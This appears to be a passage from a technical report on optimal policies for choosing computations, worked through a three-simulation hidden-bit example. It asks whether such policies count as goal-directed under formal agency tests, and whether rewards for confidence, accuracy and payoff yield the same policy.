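# Is an optimal policy for choosing computations goal-directed, and toward what? Applying formal tests of agency

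## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

A computer program that has to make a decision often cannot work out the best choice exactly, so it must also decide how much calculation to do first. Decision theorists have studied this problem since the 1960s, and they can define a best policy for a given penalty on calculation. Philosophers and AI safety researchers have separately proposed formal tests of whether a system is an agent with goals. We can apply these tests to the policy to ask whether choosing calculations well counts as pursuing a goal and, if so, whether that goal is about the system's own beliefs or the world outside it.

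### A program that simulates before it acts

Suppose a program must pick one of two options. A hidden bit, W, equally likely to be 0 or 1, determines which option is right. The program scores 1 for picking the right option and 0 for picking the wrong one. Before it picks, it can run up to three simulations. Each simulation indicates the true value of W with probability 0.8, independently of the others, and lowers the program's score by 0.05.

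A simulation of this kind is a *computation*, meaning an internal step that uses resources and changes what the program believes. Here "believes" means only that the program stores a probability that W is 1. This probability starts at 0.5. If the first simulation points to 1, Bayes' rule raises it to 0.8. A second simulation that agrees raises it to 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94, and one that disagrees returns it to 0.5. The program's *belief state* consists of the probabilities it holds after the computations so far. A *policy* is a rule that gives the next step, either another computation or stopping, for every belief state the program could reach. With a limit of three computations, the rule may also depend on how many are left. After stopping, the program performs an act, A, and an outcome, X, follows in the world. Here A is the option it picks, and X is whether the pick was right.

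Game-playing programs face a larger version of the same problem. In *Selecting Computations*, Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) discuss Go programs that simulate many random games from the current position before making a move. They call the choice of move the object-level decision and the choice of which sequences of moves to explore the metalevel decision. They trace the idea of using decision theory to solve the metalevel decision to Matheson (1968) and, independently, I. J. Good (1968). Good later used the term "Type II rationality" to describe agents that solve the metalevel decision optimally before they act.

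The simulations have not changed W, and the program has not yet picked an option. Its behavior still looks purposeful, because it uses computation now for a later benefit and chooses each step based on the result of the last one. Anyone who watched it run a third simulation because the first two disagreed would say it was trying to find something out.

Simulated actions also differ from real ones in their consequences. Hay and colleagues compare simulation with bandit problems, in which a gambler learns about several slot machines by playing them. Each play is a real action that can lose money, whereas simulating a disastrous move in Go usually takes no more computation than simulating a good one. Programmers had nonetheless used bandit algorithms to guide simulations. According to Hay and colleagues, this biases the program against exploring options that currently look poor, and it leaves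 out any notion of when to stop, which the program needs because it must eventually act.

*When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (Hanna and Corrado, 2025) describes something similar in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and reward. It defines thinking as actions that bring no reward directly and leave the external state unchanged, but lead to better-rewarded actions afterwards. It proves that an optimal policy in its model never thinks, because the policy could immediately take whatever action it would take after thinking and collect the reward sooner. The proof relies on a thought always having the same effect in the same situation. It does not carry over to the hidden bit, because the result of a simulation is unknown until the program runs it, so the program cannot skip the simulation and go straight to the action it would choose afterwards.

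### Diagrams, interventions and expected utility

Several of the tests use a *causal diagram*, a drawing in which each node is a variable and each arrow is a direct influence. Chance nodes stand for variables that nature or a random process determines. Decision nodes stand for choices, and the policy can take into account any variable with an arrow into the decision node. Utility nodes stand for the quantities that good choices make large.

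In the diagram for the hidden bit, each simulation's result has an arrow from W, because the result depends on W's value, and another from the choice to run that simulation. The results have arrows to the belief state, which has arrows to the later choices and the act A. Both A and W have arrows to the outcome X. The utility node has an arrow from X and one from each choice to compute, because computing costs money. The *descendants* of a node are the nodes reachable from it by following arrows forward. The act, the outcome and the utility are descendants of the first choice to compute, but W is not, because no arrow enters it.

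An *intervention* sets a variable from outside, cutting the arrows into it and leaving the rest of the system to run as before. This differs from observing the variable. If the program runs one simulation and the result is 1, the probability that W is 1 is 0.8. If an engineer instead overwrites the stored result with a 1, the program's belief state still moves to 0.8, but the true chance that W is 1 stays at 0.5, because the engineer has cut the link between W and the result. An intervention on a variable can alter only its descendants. One can also intervene on a *mechanism*, the rule by which a variable depends on its causes, for example by making the simulations 60% reliable instead of 80%.

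*Expected utility* is the average of the possible utilities, each weighted by its probability. Picking an option immediately has an expected utility of 0.5. Running one simulation and following it gives 0.8 − 0.05 = 0.75. Always running three and following the majority is right 89.6% of the time, which leaves 0.746 after subtracting 0.15 for the simulations, slightly worse than running one. Both rules fix the number of simulations in advance, and a policy can do better by looking at the early results before deciding whether to run more. The *optimal metalevel policy* is the rule for computing and stopping with the highest expected final reward minus computing costs.

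### Three questions inside "a goal about the world"

People who ask whether such a policy is directed at the world may have any of three questions in mind.

*Does the reward mention the world?* A confidence reward depends only on the final belief state, for instance the probability the program finally assigns to the value of W it considers most likely. An accuracy reward depends on how well the final belief fits W itself, and a payoff reward depends on the outcome X. Only the confidence reward leaves out the world, but this can be hard to tell from a formula. In the model of Hay and colleagues, the reward for stopping is the expected utility of the best-looking option, given the simulation results so far. The belief state alone determines that number, so formally it is a reward for a state of belief. But they use it because it is also the expected payoff of a real act.

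*Can the choices change the world?* This is a question about arrows, and its answer can differ from the previous one. A weather forecaster who is paid for accuracy has a reward that refers to tomorrow's rain but cannot affect the rain. Conversely, a program can warm the room it runs in even if its reward doesn't refer to temperature. In *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* (2021), Steven Byrnes separates the consequences of a processing step that stay within the algorithm from those that pass through the real world. The first kind would be the same if the computer sat in a sealed bunker at the bottom of the ocean. Byrnes accepts that every step on a physical chip also has some real-world consequences. He cares whether those consequences are part of the reason the step is there or only a side effect, as a tornado would be if a butterfly's flapping caused it months later.

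*Would the policy change if the world worked differently?* This is one way of making Byrnes's "reason" precise. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, base their definition of an agent on it: roughly, a system counts as an agent if a change in how its actions affect the world would lead it to adopt a different policy. Suppose that both options paid 1 whatever W was. A policy chosen for its payoff would then run no simulations, since they would be pure cost. A policy chosen for getting W right would go on running them exactly as before. In the original problem the two could have behaved identically. (Someone, or some process, has to choose the policy again after the change. A fixed table of instructions would adapt to nothing.)

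The questions have different answers for a program rewarded for accuracy. Its reward depends on W, which its computations cannot change, although they can change the act and the outcome. Changing how much the options are worth does not change its policy, but changing how reliable the simulations are may. Whether this counts as having a goal about the world depends on which of the questions one cares about.

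### Why anyone asks

The question matters in practice because researchers have proposed AI systems that predict without pursuing goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed one called Scientist AI, which would explain observations and answer questions with probabilities. The worry is that goal-directed behaviour could arise without any designer specifying it. *Goals Without Authors*, from LawZero, the organisation building Scientist AI, calls this implicit agency. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues) ties goal-directedness to preferences about the environment, so that a chess engine has it and an ordinary classifier does not. The designers hope to keep such preferences out by never letting the real-world effects of the system's answers feed back into its training.

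Such a predictor still has to calculate, and exact calculation is infeasible. Bengio and colleagues give the example of inferring from wet grass that it has rained. An exact answer requires a sum over every other kind of weather and over everything the question leaves unstated, such as whether someone turned on the sprinklers. They propose a neural network that gives a fast approximate answer, with an optional slower stage that generates explanations, arguments and proofs to improve it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version, in which a component called the Explainer suggests intermediate statements and the system averages over a small sample of them. A good proof sketch, for example, may justify more confidence in a conjecture than the network's first guess would. Something must make the metalevel decision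 about which explanations to try and when to stop.

The 2026 paper does not work this part out. Its accuracy claims hold in the limit of unlimited data and computation, and Bengio and colleagues leave the corrections for finite computing outside its scope. They answer the general worry about approximation by arguing that limits on computing do not by themselves create a reward for steering the world. That seems right, but it leaves open what a system is doing when it uses its limited computing as well as possible.

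Gwern Branwen bluntly states the opposing view in the 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Branwen treats the choice of what to compute as a kind of action, and counts the amount of computation and the selection of inputs and intermediate states among the "actions internal to a computation". The methods that learn to act in the world can also learn to make these choices, so Branwen argues that a system with more agency will also be better at plain inference, and that competition will favour it. Branwen also denies that there is any hard boundary between an algorithm and its environment. The essay collects many deep learning results from the time in which letting a network decide where to look, or how long to keep computing, improved its performance. Those results support the claim that choosing computations is useful, but they are much weaker evidence that a system which chooses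 computations well will come to prefer one state of the outside world to another. Much of the disagreement is about whether the second claim follows from the first.

Readers of the 2025 proposal argued over the same step in the comments under a forum post, also titled *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. One objected that a program that classifies chess moves by quality becomes a chess-playing agent as soon as someone labels its outputs "moves", with no change to the program. Another suspected that a system with more agency gets more ability from the same amount of computing. A defender of the proposal answered that powerful agents are dangerous because they choose outputs for their results, so their outputs must vary with how people will respond. The defender said that a pure question-answerer's outputs follow something like truth, whatever people do with them, setting aside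 self-fulfilling predictions, where the answer itself affects what is true. This answer relies on the idea that Kenton and colleagues use, that one identifies an agent by what it would do if its outputs had different effects.

### The tests

This report applies each of five tests twice, once to goals about beliefs and once to goals about the outside world. The causal influence test checks whether any computation has causal descendants outside the machine. The adaptation test checks whether changing a mechanism changes the best policy. Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) measures how well a given utility function predicts the policy's choices. Taking the intentional stance means treating the system as if it had beliefs and desires, and finding which ones explain and predict its behavior. The last test is to look inside the program for a stored goal and a search for ways to reach it. Programs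 that behave identically can differ in whether they have these.

These tests measure different things. Causal influence concerns what the choices can change, and adaptation concerns what the policy would do if the world were different. MEG and the intentional stance come closer to identifying what the reward mentions, but they work from behaviour, which is useful when nobody has written the reward down. Inspecting the machine's internals gives evidence about whether it represents any such reward.

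The tests of agency and the optimal metalevel policy are defined in separate literatures. This report applies the tests to the policy using those definitions, and the conclusions are its own unless the text names a source that reaches them.

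## The optimal policy, written down and solved

The theory of which computations to run grew out of an older theory of which information to gather. In 1966 the decision theorist Ronald Howard proposed valuing information by how much it should improve a later decision. According to Hay and colleagues, Matheson applied this idea to calculation, while Good came to it through computer chess. Between 1988 and 1991 Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald extended it to a many-step problem, in which a program runs one computation, gets the result and chooses again. They added an explicit model of what each computation might reveal and used it to control search in the board game Othello.

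### The metalevel decision process

A *Markov decision process* is the standard model of a choice made in steps. It lists the possible states, the choices available in each, the probability of each next state given the current state and choice, and the reward for each step. Hay and colleagues put the choice of computations into this form. They start from the utilities of the available options, U₁ to Uₖ, and a set of possible computations. A joint probability distribution covers the utilities and the results, and so fixes what each result would reveal about each option. With a cost c for every computation, this gives a *metalevel decision process*:

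- A state is the sequence of results so far. At the start it is empty.
- In each state the program can run one of the computations still allowed, or stop.
- Running a computation has reward −c and adds its result to the state. The probability of each result depends on the results already in.
- Stopping in state s has reward maxᵢ μᵢ(s), where μᵢ(s) is the expected utility of option i given the results in s.

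The last line assumes that the program picks the best-looking option once it stops, so the policy only has to settle which computations to run and when to stop. (One can read this reward in more than one way, which is the subject of the next section.)

In the three-computation example the options are "0" and "1", and exactly one of them has utility 1. The order of the results doesn't matter. They matter only through the probability they give to W being 1, which determines both the value of stopping and the chances of the next result. The state can therefore be the belief, which is how Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to select computations*, define metalevel states in general. Hay and colleagues note that a budget can also be part of the state. Because the example allows only three computations, its state consists of a belief and the number of computations left.

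A policy's value is its expected total reward. Hay and colleagues show that it always has the form

V = E[ maxᵢ μᵢ(S) − c × N ],

where N is the number of computations the program ends up running and S is the state in which it stops. Both are random, because they depend on the results. The optimal metalevel policy makes V as large as possible from every state, and stops when stopping and computing are equally good.

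### Solving the example backwards

With so few states, we can find the optimal policy by *backward induction*, which solves the last choice first and then uses its value to solve the one before. *Search as Computation Allocation* (Tuisov, 2026) gives a recent version of the proof that this works whenever the number of steps and the number of possible results are finite, and that the program gains nothing by randomizing.

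Each result multiplies or divides the odds that W is 1 by four. The probability that W is 1 can therefore only be 0.5, 0.8, 0.941 or 0.985, or one minus these values when the evidence favours 0. By symmetry, we only need to track the probability of the more likely answer, which is also the expected payoff of stopping.

Suppose the program has run two computations and has one left. If the two disagreed, the belief is back at 0.5. Stopping is worth 0.5, and a third computation is worth 0.8 − 0.05 = 0.75, so the program should run it. If the two agreed, the belief is 0.941. A third result would raise it to 0.985 or lower it to 0.8, but the program would pick the same option in both cases. Running the third computation would only lower the expected value by 0.05, so the program should stop.

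One step earlier, one result is in and the belief is 0.8. The second result will agree with the first with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Agreement leads to a state worth 0.941, and disagreement leads to the state just valued at 0.75. Running the second computation is therefore worth 0.68 × 0.941 + 0.32 × 0.75 − 0.05 = 0.83, compared with 0.8 for stopping. At the beginning, the first computation always leads to a belief of 0.8 in one answer or the other, so it is worth 0.83 − 0.05 = 0.78, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

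| Computations left | Probability of the likelier answer | Value of stopping | Value of computing, then continuing optimally | Best step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.78 | compute |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.83 | compute |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | compute |
| 1 | 0.941 | 0.941 | 0.891 | stop |
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | none possible | stop |

(The values leave out costs already paid.)

The optimal policy is to run two computations, and a third only if they disagree. In 68% of cases the program stops after two and is right with probability 0.941. In the other 32% it runs all three and is right with probability 0.8. Overall it is right 89.6% of the time and runs 2.32 computations on average, so the policy's value is 0.896 − 2.32 × 0.05 = 0.78.

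Always running three computations is just as accurate, because a third result can't change the choice when the first two agree, but the penalty for running the third every time lowers the value to 0.746. The table also shows why the state has to include the number of computations left. At a belief of 0.8, the optimal policy runs another computation when two are left and acts when none are. The table omits the belief 0.985 because a program following the optimal policy never reaches it.

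### Why one step of lookahead is not enough

A simpler rule is to ask, before each computation, whether its result alone would improve the decision by more than the computation costs. Hay and colleagues call this the *myopic policy*. It values each computation as if the program had to stop straight afterwards.

In the example, the myopic policy runs the first computation, which raises the chance of a correct pick from 0.5 to 0.8 at a cost of 0.05. If a second result agreed with the first (probability 0.68), the program would make the same pick and be right with probability 0.941. If it disagreed (probability 0.32), the two options would be equally likely to be correct, and the program could do no better than guess. The chance of being right after a second computation is therefore 0.68 × 0.941 + 0.32 × 0.5 = 0.8, the same as after one. So the myopic policy stops after one computation, and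 its value is 0.75.

The second computation changes the belief but cannot by itself improve the choice of act. It is worth running because it shows whether a third would be useful. Tuisov distinguishes the *myopic value of computation*, which assumes that the program stops after the next result, from the *dynamic value*, which assumes that it continues optimally. After the first result, the second computation has a net myopic value of −0.05 and a net dynamic value of +0.03, which accounts for the entire difference in value between the two policies.

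Hay and colleagues prove that whenever the myopic policy computes, the optimal policy does too, so the myopic policy can only err by stopping too soon. If one more computation followed by stopping beats stopping now, then the best way of continuing must also beat stopping now, since it is at least as good as that plan. The converse fails, but they prove a partial version of it. If the program cannot leave a set of states by computing, and the myopic policy stops in every one of them, then so does the optimal policy. This explains the pattern in the table. From a belief of 0.941 with one computation left, a further result can lead only to states where the program has to stop, so the myopic policy's choice is reliable. From 0.8 with two left, a further result can lead to 0.5, where even the myopic policy would compute, so the partial converse does not apply.

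The condition can also be stated in terms of diminishing returns. Callaway and colleagues note that the myopic policy is optimal if each computation improves the decision by less than the one before, and that it otherwise deliberates too little. In their example, an emergency manager runs simulations to decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado. One simulation may not be reassuring enough to call off an evacuation when two or more would be. *Learning When to Think* (Salla and Stepputtis, 2026) gives a similar condition for neural networks that refine their internal representation several times before acting. With diminishing returns, the network should stop at the first refinement whose gain is too small to justify the extra computation. Otherwise, a later gain can justify continuing through an unhelpful refinement. In the three-computation example, the first, second and third computations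 raise accuracy by 0.30, 0 and 0.096, so returns fall and then rise.

The program would need to do more than consider computations in larger batches. After the first result, a fixed plan to run two more would cost 0.10 and gain only 0.096. The optimal plan has the same gain but runs the last computation only 32% of the time, so its expected cost is 0.05 + 0.32 × 0.05 = 0.066. To see that the second computation is worth running, one has to consider each belief it might lead to and what the program would do there.

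How much this matters depends on the problem. Hay and colleagues simulated a choice among 25 options with unknown success rates. They found that the myopic policy stopped improving as the penalty for each computation fell, because it soon reached states where no single simulation could change its choice. Callaway and colleagues tested a yes-or-no prediction with up to 29 pieces of noisy evidence, a problem small enough to solve exactly by backward induction. A policy they tuned by trial and error came within about 5% of the optimum at every penalty. It beat the myopic policy by 7% to 36% at penalties where the optimal policy made more than one observation.

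In some problems, the myopic policy loses nothing. *Cognitive Friction* (2026) describes a simulated diagnostic task with a heavy penalty for delay. Adding a further step of lookahead, at several weights, changed neither the stopping time nor the accuracy over 200 runs. After each laboratory query, no remaining query was worth making. The paper concludes that the myopic rule is exactly optimal there. That may well be true, but the test added only one step of lookahead, so it could have missed a gain that needed several more queries together. One-step rules remain in use, partly because they take little computation. *DeepJEPA* (2026), which describes a system that predicts the effects of imagined actions, states its ideal rule for refining a prediction as a one-step rule.

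### Larger problems

The limit of three keeps the example small, but an optimal policy need not have a maximum number of computations. Without the limit, the best rule is to compute until one answer is two results ahead, which could take any number of computations because the results can keep cancelling each other out. This rule raises the value slightly, to 0.794, and the average number of computations to 2.94.

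Hay and colleagues prove an upper bound on the average number of computations an optimal policy performs in any metalevel decision process of their kind. The bound is the value of perfect information divided by c, where the value of perfect information is how much the program's expected payoff would rise if it knew the utility of every option without computing. Computing cannot raise the expected payoff by more than this, and an optimal policy must do at least as well as stopping at once, even after subtracting c for each computation. So c times the expected number of computations cannot exceed the value of perfect information. In the example, perfect information would raise the payoff from 0.5 to 1, so the bound is 0.5/0.05 = 10 computations. The true average is well below that, with or without the limit.

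The same bound doesn't hold for every single run, and an optimal policy can spend more on a decision than the decision is worth. Hay and colleagues show this with a counterexample that follows Abraham Wald's 1945 work on sequential testing and works much like the unlimited hidden bit. Suppose ten results have cancelled out exactly, which happens about once in 300 runs. The program has then spent 0.50, as much as perfect information was worth at the start, and it can't recover that money by stopping. The belief is 0.5 again, stopping is worth 0.5 and continuing is worth 0.794, just as at the beginning, so the optimal policy continues. Hay and colleagues describe this as the possibility of computing forever, though their theorem implies that the chance of never stopping is zero.

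Some other problems do have a maximum number of simulations. If one option has a known success rate and the other's rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, Hay and colleagues prove that the optimal policy runs at most 1/(4c) − 3 simulations, where c is the cost of each one. At a cost of 0.01, that is 22. Each simulation moves the estimated success rate less than the one before, until another simulation can't be worth its cost. This never happens with the hidden bit, because every result shifts the odds by the same factor of four.

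The three-computation example also has only one kind of computation, so its policy is only a rule for when to stop. Usually the program must also choose what to compute. Hay and colleagues give a case with three options. The first is worth −1.5 or 1.5 and the second 0.25 or 1.75, in each case with equal probability, while the third has a known value. The program can find out exactly what either uncertain option is worth, at a loss of 0.2 each time. If the known option is worth 0, the program should examine the first option first, because that plan is worth 1.05 and starting with the second is worth 1.01. If the known option is worth 1, it should start with the second, which is worth 1.20 against 1.14 for starting with the first. Neither computation gives information about the known option, but its value affects the order because the program can fall back on it. Learning that the second option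 is worth only 0.25 would make the program switch to a known option worth 1, but would not by itself change its choice if the known option were worth 0.

In many bandit problems, one can give each slot machine a score that depends only on its own record and always play the machine with the highest score. No such score exists for computations in general, because their value depends on the other acts available. *Principles of Metalevel Control*, a later thesis by Hay, covers both the bounds and this dependence.

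Finding the optimal policy is usually infeasible for problems of realistic size. Russell and Subramanian point out in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* that choosing computations also takes computation, and that the metalevel problem is often harder than the original one. The values in the table above don't include the work of producing the table. Under the standard Russell and Subramanian prefer, *bounded optimality*, the optimal program is the best one that a given machine can run, counting all of its processing. The optimal metalevel policy is better understood as an ideal to compare programs with, although a program can store it when the problem is as small as the hidden bit.

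### An optimal policy that never thinks

Hanna and Corrado's theorem that an optimal policy never thinks seems to contradict all of this. Their model, a *thought MDP*, combines the state of the environment with a thought state, such as the text a language model has written to itself. At each step the policy selects an ordinary action, which can earn a reward and change the environment, or a thought action, which changes only the thought state. The model has no explicit penalty for thinking, but rewards are never negative and each step of delay multiplies their value by a discount factor γ below 1, so delaying a positive reward by thinking makes it worth less.

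Thinking k times before acting multiplies the value by γᵏ, and the proof removes that loss by rewriting the policy to act at once. The proof depends on this rewrite being allowed. If the environment state is a chess position, a policy in this model can be any table that assigns a move to every position, including the table of best moves. The model doesn't limit what the table can contain or include the work of finding it. If W were part of the environment state in the hidden-bit problem, the optimal policy would pick the right option at once and earn 1, with no simulations.

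The metalevel decision process does not allow that table. The program can only pick the option that looks best given the results so far. At a belief of 0.5, it cannot adopt the pick it would make at 0.941, because that pick depends on further results. Russell and Subramanian include this restriction in their definition of metalevel rationality. A metalevel-rational system finds the best combination of computations and action "under the constraint that the action must be selected by the computation". Without this constraint, the best combination would always be to take the right action without computing anything.

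Dropping Hanna and Corrado's assumption that thoughts have predictable effects would not be enough to make thinking worthwhile. If a thought action tossed a coin unrelated to any reward and stored the result, acting at once would still be better. A thought is worthwhile only if its result carries information that is relevant to the payoff and that the policy could not otherwise use. In a thought MDP, an action's expected reward is the same in every thought state, whereas in the three-computation example, the expected payoff of picking "1" rises from 0.5 before the first computation to 0.8 after a result of 1.

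The hidden fact need not be random for this to apply. Whether a chess position is a forced win follows from the position, so a program that has the position in memory already has, in one sense, all the information. Tuisov makes the same point about search problems, where the uncertainty can come entirely from the program's limited computing. A policy in a thought MDP can respond to anything that follows from the environment state, while a policy in a metalevel decision process can respond only to what the program has worked out. Real systems fall between the two. Hanna and Corrado leave partly observable environments and agents of limited capacity to later work.

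They also show why thinking can appear during training even though the optimal policy doesn't need it. In one example, an agent that must walk along a corridor to a goal starts with a bad policy attached to one thought state and a good policy attached to another. After one round of improvement, it learns to switch thought states and then walk to the goal. After ten rounds, it walks straight there without switching. In a grid world, an agent pretrained to visit two corners separately learned to visit both in turn by giving itself a cue for each. The share of its steps used for these cues settled at about 15%.

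Their test with language models supports the same conclusion. Eleven models had to add five four-digit numbers, and none got more than about 7% of the sums right when answering directly. With the correct partial sums written into the prompt, accuracy ranged from 28.5% to 96.1%. The researchers supplied those partial sums, so the result shows how much a good intermediate state helps, not that the models would have reached it themselves. It does suggest that these models were far from containing the full table of answers.

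In a thought MDP, further training can in principle remove the need to think, because the policy can learn the right action for every state. Training cannot remove that need here, because the hidden bit W takes a fresh value each time and the program can learn about it only by running computations. Even a perfectly trained program would still run two or three of them before it acts.

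## Three rewards that give the same policy

In the three-computation example, the reward for stopping is max(b, 1 − b), where b is the probability the program assigns to W being 1. A designer could use this formula to reward the program for being sure, for being right, or for what its act brings about, and the resulting policy would be the same in each case.

### One formula, three diagrams

The confidence reward pays max(b, 1 − b) for ending with belief b, whether or not the belief is correct. Its causal diagram follows the one in the introduction as far as the final belief, which has an arrow straight to the utility node. The act and the outcome may also appear in the diagram, but neither has an arrow to utility. (In all three diagrams, each choice to compute also has an arrow to utility, for its cost.)

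For the accuracy reward, the program reports the value of W that is more likely under its final belief, and the reward is 1 if the report matches W and 0 otherwise. The diagram keeps the arrow from the final belief to utility and adds one directly from W. The payoff reward uses the introduction's diagram, so the final belief affects the reward only through the act A and the outcome X. Unlike a report, which affects only the score, an act changes something in the world, and the reward depends on that change.

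| Reward | What it depends on | Payment if two results agree and the program stops | What the payer has to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | final belief | always 0.941 | the program's final belief |
| Accuracy | final belief and W | 1 with probability 0.941, otherwise 0 | the report and W |
| Payoff | X | 1 with probability 0.941, otherwise 0 | the outcome |

The three rewards can be very different on a single run. If two simulations agree and both are wrong, the confidence reward is still 0.941 and the other two rewards are zero.

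The averages are equal as long as the program's beliefs are calibrated. Let S be the state in which the program stops, and U* the utility of the option it then picks. Its expected payoff is

E[ U* ] = E[ E( U* | S ) ] = E[ maxᵢ μᵢ(S) ].

The first step uses the law of total expectation, which says that the average of a quantity over all runs equals the average, across final states, of its average within each state. The second step holds because the state determines the pick and, if the beliefs are calibrated, the true average utility of that pick equals the utility the program calculated for it. In the example, the optimal policy's average confidence is 0.68 × 0.941 + 0.32 × 0.8 = 0.896, the same as its rate of correct picks. The same calculation applies to the accuracy reward, with the report in place of the pick.

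Choosing when to stop doesn't upset this, because the policy can respond only to the results, and the belief already takes all of them into account. (It would be upset if someone who could see W stopped the program at convenient moments.)

The argument holds from any state and for any policy, so backward induction finds the same values in every row of the previous section's table, whichever reward the designer had in mind. Callaway and colleagues note in a footnote that if the agent's model is unbiased, the belief-based reward has the same expectation as the true external reward and a lower variance. In the example, leaving out computing costs, the standard deviation across runs is 0.07 for the confidence reward and 0.31 for the payoff. A designer who cares only about payoff might still train a program on confidence, because fewer runs are enough to estimate the average.

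### Every convex reward is the payoff of some decision

An act that pays u₁ if W is 1 and u₀ if W is 0 has an expected payoff of b × u₁ + (1 − b) × u₀, which is a straight line when plotted against b. If a program can choose among several acts, its best expected payoff at each b is the highest of their lines. The upper edge of a set of lines is always *convex*, meaning that a straight line drawn between two points on it never passes below it. In the right-or-wrong case, for example, the upper edge of the lines b and 1 − b is a V.

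Conversely, any convex confidence reward is the best expected payoff in some decision problem. The tangent at each point of the reward curve is a straight line, so its heights at b = 1 and b = 0 can serve as the payoffs of an act. No tangent rises above the curve and each one touches it, so choosing the best act at each belief gives back the original curve. John McCarthy in 1956 and Leonard Savage in 1971 used this connection to work out which payments give a forecaster a reason to report honestly. Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, treat the result as well known and restate it for measures of uncertainty, which are concave (convex curves turned upside down) and equal zero at certainty. Each such measure is the expected loss, in some decision problem, from not knowing the state of the world.

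The best-known example uses *entropy*, H(b) = −b log₂ b − (1 − b) log₂(1 − b), which is 1 bit at a belief of 0.5 and 0 at certainty. The confidence reward is 1 − H(b). The matching accuracy reward is the *logarithmic score*, or 1 plus the base-2 logarithm of the probability the program gave to the true value of W. For the payoff version, let the program bet all its money on W at double or nothing, splitting it between the two values, and let its utility be the number of times its money doubles. It does best by splitting the money in proportion to its beliefs. At a belief of 0.8, it stakes 80% on the likelier value and ends up with 1.6 times its money if that value is right and 0.4 times if it is wrong. The average is 0.28 doublings, which equals 1 − H(0.8). Frankel and Kamenica trace this derivation of entropy to a 1956 paper by John Kelly.

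This reward leads to a different policy from max(b, 1 − b). Under the right-or-wrong score, a third simulation is worthless once two have agreed. Under 1 − H(b), it raises the expected reward by 0.065, because the gambler would adjust the stakes. That is more than the cost of 0.05, so the optimal policy always runs all three. (With natural logarithms instead of base 2 the gain would be only 0.045, and the program would stop after two. What matters is the size of the reward relative to the cost of computing.)

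Different decision problems can give the same curve. As Frankel and Kamenica note, entropy also arises when someone chooses a code to keep messages about the world as short as possible on average. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, start from the decision problem and define its generalized entropy as the smallest expected loss available to someone with given beliefs. For the right-or-wrong problem this is 1 − max(b, 1 − b), the chance of an error. They assume that the state of the world does not depend on the decision maker's act, which here means that the pick cannot change W.

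The tangents to the entropy curve become vertical at certainty, where the payoff for being wrong must be minus infinity, since a gambler who stakes everything on the wrong value is ruined. Frankel and Kamenica allow infinitely negative payoffs for this reason. Corrao, Fudenberg and Levine (2023), in *On Concave Functions over Lotteries*, object to their theorem with a three-outcome counterexample, in which acts can get arbitrarily close to the required payoff at a particular belief but none reaches it. The objection appears to work only if payoffs must be finite. An act that would be infinitely bad in a case the program has ruled out doesn't lower its expected payoff, and adding such acts seems to fill the gap. The problem doesn't arise with the hidden bit, because simulations that are 80% reliable never bring the belief to exactly 0 or 1.

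### Machines that are rewarded for knowing

Engineers have faced the same choice of readings in *active perception*, where a machine decides what to look at. They usually model this as a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), in which the machine can observe the state only indirectly. Rewards in a POMDP normally depend on states and actions. In *A POMDP Extension with Belief-dependent Rewards*, Araya-López, Buffet and colleagues let rewards depend on the machine's beliefs instead. They prove that if the reward is a convex function of those beliefs, so is the value of acting optimally, so existing planning methods need only small changes.

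They also consider the objection that information is always a means to something else, so a properly specified problem should never need such a reward. They answer that designers often separate gathering information from using it. Someone who sets up a surveillance system may not know what it will find or how people should react. *Exploiting Submodular Value Functions for Scaling Up Active Perception* (Satsangi, Whiteson and colleagues, 2020) gives a similar answer. Perception arguably always serves a decision, but here somebody outside the model, such as a human operator, makes that decision. This concedes much of the objection, because the designer chose to reward confidence within the model for the sake of a payoff elsewhere.

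Another approach gives the machine extra *prediction actions*, which are guesses that don't affect the world but earn a reward if they match the hidden state. Satsangi and colleagues prove that the two approaches are equivalent when the belief reward is the maximum of a finite set of linear functions of the belief. Each function becomes one prediction action, and every policy keeps the same value, provided that the machine always makes its best guess. This extends the equivalence of confidence and accuracy to tasks with many steps and changing hidden states. In *Multi-agent active perception with prediction rewards* (2020), the belief reward comes only at the end, after a sum of ordinary rewards. The metalevel decision process has the same form, with a reward of −c for each computation followed by a convex function of the final belief.

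Curved rewards such as negative entropy have to be approximated by a limited number of tangents. Satsangi and colleagues give an example with two tangents, at beliefs of 0.3 and 0.7, which give a reward of about −0.35 for a correct guess and −1.2 for a wrong one. This is a right-or-wrong score on a different scale. With that approximation, a third simulation in the three-computation example would again have no value after two had agreed, although under the entropy reward itself it can be worth running.

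Satsangi, Lim and colleagues (2020) bound the error in *Maximizing Information Gain in Partially Observable Environments via Prediction Rewards*. After a constant shift, the negative entropy and the expected right-or-wrong reward differ by at most log(e + n − 1) − 1, where n is the number of possible answers and the logarithm is natural. For two answers the bound is 0.31, which is loose because entropy itself only ranges from 0 to 0.69. The right-or-wrong reward is practical because it doesn't require calculating the machine's beliefs. The researchers trained one neural network to select sensors and another to predict the hidden variable, and rewarded the first when the second was right. They used the method to track people in a shopping mall. Unlike a confidence reward, it requires knowing the true answers during training.

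An observer who sees only which computations a program runs therefore cannot tell which of the three rewards the program is maximizing, but can learn something about the reward's shape. For example, a program that runs a third simulation after two have agreed is not maximizing the right-or-wrong score if each simulation carries any penalty. It could still be minimizing its entropy, maximizing a logarithmic score, or betting money.

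Even the shape of the reward can be only partly recovered from the policy. Suppose the program received an extra 10 whenever W was 1, whatever it picked. The stopping reward would be max(b, 1 − b) + 10b. Calibrated beliefs do not drift on average, so the average final value of b is 0.5 under every policy. The extra term therefore adds 5 to the value of each policy and changes none of the choices. The same holds for a bonus of any size, so the program's choice of computations can't show whether it has such a stake in W being 1.

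### Free evidence and the point of inquiry

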